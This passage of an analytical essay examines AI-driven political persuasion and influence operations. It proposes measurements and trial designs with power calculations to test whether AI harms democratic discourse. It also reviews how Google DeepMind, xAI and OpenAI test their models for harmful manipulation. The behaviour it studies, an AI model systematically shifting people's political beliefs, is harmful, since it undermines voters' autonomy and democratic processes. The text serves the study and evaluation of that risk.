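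Proving that an account belongs to a person raises similar difficulties. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger checks but warn that millions of people lack formal identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A verified person can also paste in whatever an AI has written. The researchers suggest acting against companies that sell fake followers and coordinated campaigns, and giving users optional software that flags posts likely to come from a swarm. The software would run on the user's device, so no central authority would have to decide what people see.

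### Trusted outlets and honest institutions

The history of earlier media better supports slower remedies. Simon and Altay note that when Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed the news at once because they trusted journalists on such matters and all the reports agreed. Such trust depends on outlets having been right before. The experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung* suggests that fakes can even make such an outlet more valuable to its readers.

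Comparisons between countries give similar results. In one study that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe, right-leaning digital media increased the far-right vote in Europe, especially in the south. In northern Europe, public broadcasters and news media with high standards seemed to weaken the effect. Mobile internet raised confidence in the least corrupt governments and lowered it elsewhere. These countries differ in many other ways, so neither comparison proves that good broadcasting or honest government protects a society. Both plausibly do, but they take years to build, while AI models change within months.

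Weimar Germany shows the danger of a quicker solution, which is to let the government control political information. Its government kept extremists off the radio and favoured its own side in the news, which Adena and colleagues estimate lowered the Nazi vote by about four percentage points in 1930. But it had also put the stations under government control, so Hitler took them over when he became chancellor in January 1933. A government that gave itself the power to decide what AI assistants tell people about politics might use it well, but its successor would inherit that power.

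## Measurements that would tell the two sides apart

Whether a government needs new powers over AI depends on how much harm AI does. The history of older media can't settle that question, but new measurements could settle part of it, as long as people worried about AI and sceptics expect different results.

The table lists six things researchers could measure, with the predictions that follow from each side's arguments. Both sides expect the outcomes in the second column, so observing them would not show which side is right.

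| Quantity | Both sides expect | The worried expect | Sceptics expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of opinion change | Most of the effect of one conversation fades within months | Repeated conversations add up | Later conversations only restore what has faded |
| Share of public discussion that coordinated accounts start | The number of fake accounts grows | Real people and news outlets take up more and more of their topics | Hardly anyone notices most of their posts |
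| Agreement on basic facts | Some disagreement remains | Heavy users of assistants drift apart, or share the same mistakes | Users become more accurate and so agree more |
| Acceptance of results by election losers | Losers trust the count less than winners do | The gap grows where AI fakes are common, even after sound counts | The gap depends on what losing politicians say |
| Time agencies take to process public input | More letters and comments arrive | Delays persist after agencies adopt AI tools | Delays shrink again within a few years |
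| Success in passing and enforcing decisions | Some governments stall for reasons unrelated to AI | Bodies that take public input online drop or delay more decisions | Such bodies do no worse than similar ones |

Much of what makes the news, including counts of AI-generated advertisements and suspended accounts, doesn't help settle the disagreement because both sides expect it. If both sides gave a result a 90 per cent chance, seeing it shouldn't change an undecided reader's odds that the worried side is right. If the worried side gave it 60 per cent and the sceptics gave it 20 per cent, seeing it should triple those odds.

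A society could also do well on some of these measures for bad reasons. People might agree on a falsehood, or an agency might clear its backlog by ignoring letters. Researchers therefore need to check whether shared beliefs are true and whether staff read the letters they receive. Losers are right to reject a rigged count, so surveys of whether losers accept the result should focus on elections that independent observers found sound.

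### Why election results are a poor test

An election result combines the effects of everything that influenced voters. Almost anything could have changed the winner of a race decided by 0.1 percentage points, while AI could move three points of the vote in a landslide without changing who won. If both parties use the same tools, the effects may cancel out in the result while trust in the election falls.

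Vote shares also change between elections for many other reasons. If those changes have a standard deviation of three points, reliably detecting a one-point effect of AI would take about 140 elections with heavy AI use and 140 similar ones without it. No country holds that many comparable national elections, and AI would change greatly while researchers waited for them.

### How many people a trial needs

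The figure of 140 comes from a power calculation. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. They also usually set a significance level of 5 per cent, which means accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare how two groups vote, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

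Here p is the share voting for a candidate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In a near-even vote, p is about 0.5, so detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 3.9 million people per group, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 39,000. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

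Detecting the 0.07-point shift estimated earlier for a campaign's own chatbot would take about eight million people per group, but a trial large enough to detect the one-point shift estimated for a popular one-sided assistant is feasible. A trial with 1,000 people per group can reliably detect only effects on votes of about six points or more, so a null result from a trial that size does not rule out smaller effects.

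Opinions are easier to study than votes, because researchers can measure them on a scale before and after an attempt to persuade people. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a one-point shift takes about 9,800 people per group. If each person also gives a rating beforehand, and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, about 3,500 per group are enough.

### Following the same people for a year

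A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could show whether the effects of persuasive conversations add up. One group would have a persuasive conversation with an AI every month for a year. The other would have neutral conversations for 11 months and a persuasive one in the twelfth. If later conversations restore what has faded, both groups' views should shift by the same amount over the year. If the effects build up as in the earlier example of monthly conversations, the first group's views should shift about five points more.

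The study could detect a five-point gap with about 140 people per group, and a one-point gap with 3,500. The larger version would cost about $200,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. The study needs no data from AI companies. Its main confounder is dropout, because people who dislike being lectured every month may leave, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it is.

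This would test deliberate persuasion. To study ordinary assistants, researchers could give a random half of a panel free access to a good one for a year or more. But many people in the control group would use an assistant anyway. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other used one, a one-point effect on users would appear as a 0.3-point difference between the groups. Detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group instead of 3,500, and subscriptions at $20 a month would cost more than $9 million.

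An AI company could make such a trial much cheaper by providing access for free. With participants' consent, it could also supply records of how often they discussed politics, which they may not remember accurately. The trial should give participants whichever version of the model is current, because one chosen at the start might be obsolete by the end.

### Launching region by region

Experiments that give assistants to individuals can't show how influence spreads to their friends, newspapers and local officials. A company could test this by introducing a new assistant region by region, in random order. Researchers would compare regions that already had it with regions that didn't yet, much as they did with Fox News and mobile internet. They could measure trust among election losers and delays at agencies, as well as individual opinions.

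The main confounder is that people in the waiting regions can use rival assistants. If the company chose the order itself, it might also start with richer places, where politics was already changing differently.

People in the same region also tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview there adds less information. By the same formula as for correlated voters, 100,000 interviews split evenly across 50 regions, with a correlation of 0.01 within regions, provide only as much information as about 4,800 independent interviews. That is enough to detect a difference of about four points in a near-even vote. Surveys before each launch would improve precision by letting researchers subtract lasting differences between regions. Adding regions would help more than adding interviews in the same regions.

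At $5 each, the interviews would cost $500,000. The company would also lose income in the regions that had to wait, and it would have to share data on how many people used the assistant in each region.

### Hiding suspected fake accounts

A platform could hide accounts that its detectors consider inauthentic from a random selection of users, then compare those users' beliefs and discussions with everyone else's. It should hide an equal number of ordinary accounts from a third group, because losing any content might change how people use the platform.

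The main weakness is that the detector would hide some real people and miss the most convincing fakes, so the experiment could find no effect because the important accounts were still visible. Users might also hear the same stories from friends whose feeds still contained the fakes. Hiding the accounts from whole communities would reduce this problem and show whether those communities took up fewer of the topics the accounts started.

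The experiment would cost a platform little beyond staff time and surveys, but outsiders can't run it without the platform's cooperation. The platform may have little reason to help because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which its revenue depends.

### Auditing public comments

Audits of comment systems need much less help from technology companies. An auditor would take a random sample of the comments an agency received, contact the people named as senders and ask whether they wrote or approved them. With 400 replies, the estimated share of fakes would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. If a third of the people sampled replied after repeated attempts, and tracing each person cost $30, the audit would cost about $36,000.

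As in Southern California, the people who reply may be unrepresentative, and some real senders will have forgotten sending anything. Records from the firms that organise letter campaigns would help check the answers.

Showing that fake comments delay decisions is hard because controversial rules attract more fakes and also take longer to settle. An agency could randomly choose which proposals get stronger identity checks or AI sorting, then compare how long decisions took, what share of genuine comments staff read, and how many decisions the agency later dropped or courts overturned. Most agencies handle too few major proposals to do this alone, so several would have to pool their results.

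### What AI companies test now

AI companies already test how manipulative their models are, but their tests are much narrower. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The April 2026 edition of those rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), says a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. That edition was still the newest in late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

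The company calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't say how many points count as "substantially". The April edition also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons and loss of human control over AI, but not manipulation, where many small effects could add up to a large one.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The model was more manipulative than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more so than earlier models. The comparison with earlier models could miss gradual change. If each generation gained one point and the test could detect only gains of three or more, five generations would gain five points without the test detecting any single gain. An alert level set below the threshold should catch this, but the company can move that level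 if it judges the risk acceptable. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the rules still rely on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* has a section on independent external testing for manipulation.

Google, at least, tests its models on people. Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to commit money in line with their final view, and the results differed between countries and topics. They published their materials, so other companies could run the same tests.

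xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on a game between two models instead. One model has 15 turns to make the other say a codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of games, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. But Grok 4 was the model that raised support for policies by 11.8 points among real people in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. A poor score in the game is therefore little reassurance.

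*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also tested how well models persuade other models. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat for every release, but researchers first need to show that the results predict effects on people. Even tests of people's opinions may be poor predictors of what people do, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and partly restored it

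OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It removed persuasion in April 2025, arguing that the problem needs solutions across society and doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation and replies that the company is treating the danger as mundane and reversible, but that the danger may not stay that way.

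OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model might have reached the critical level for hacking. There is no sign that OpenAI has added persuasion back to that framework. But it now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. The definition includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes.

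The new rules set levels of danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still developing its approach, and that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, because their effect depends on reach, which no laboratory test can measure. But a company can monitor only the models it runs itself, so it has no record of what an operator does after downloading a model and training it to persuade. The findings can also inform the wider debate only if the company publishes them.

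### An observatory for influence operations

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to collect such evidence. In this network, universities, charities and international bodies would agree on common standards for evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Platforms would supply limited data, with users' privacy protected, for approved researchers to analyse in secure systems. Journalists and whistleblowers would provide evidence that platforms lack or prefer not to share. Regulators could use the reports to decide on penalties.

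The researchers also want AI companies to submit their models to standard persuasion tests, and platforms to publish audited figures on how much of their traffic comes from bots. The observatory still appears to be only a proposal. It would depend on platforms that may refuse to cooperate, and the researchers acknowledge that politicians who benefit from manipulation may oppose it.

A list of incidents would mostly measure things that both sides expect to increase, and it would grow whenever detection improved. The observatory would be more useful if it also took regular random samples of what people see. It could then estimate what share of public discussion comes from coordinated accounts and whether that share is rising. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* gives a good reason to sample what people see, since reach varies far more than persuasiveness.

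### Results that should change minds

There would be considerably less reason to worry if a year of monthly conversations with an AI changed people's views no more than a single conversation did, in a trial large enough to rule out a one-point difference. It would also count against the worry if platforms hid coordinated accounts from whole communities and the topics people discussed hardly changed, or if agencies flooded with machine-written letters returned to their old speed while still reading nearly all the genuine ones.

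A sceptic should become more worried if the effects of conversations kept growing over the year, and even more so if an ordinary assistant that nobody had told to persuade moved regular users by several points on contested questions without making them better informed. The same is true if losers' acceptance of sound election results fell in regions that received an assistant early, compared with regions still waiting for one. For public comments, the strongest evidence would be officials making different decisions when auditors removed the fake comments before the officials read the file.

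Both sides should give less weight to a result from a single country. A trial in Denmark, where people trust their institutions and can choose among several AI assistants, would provide little evidence about a country where the government controls the only assistant. Researchers are also least likely to get permission to run a trial in that kind of country.
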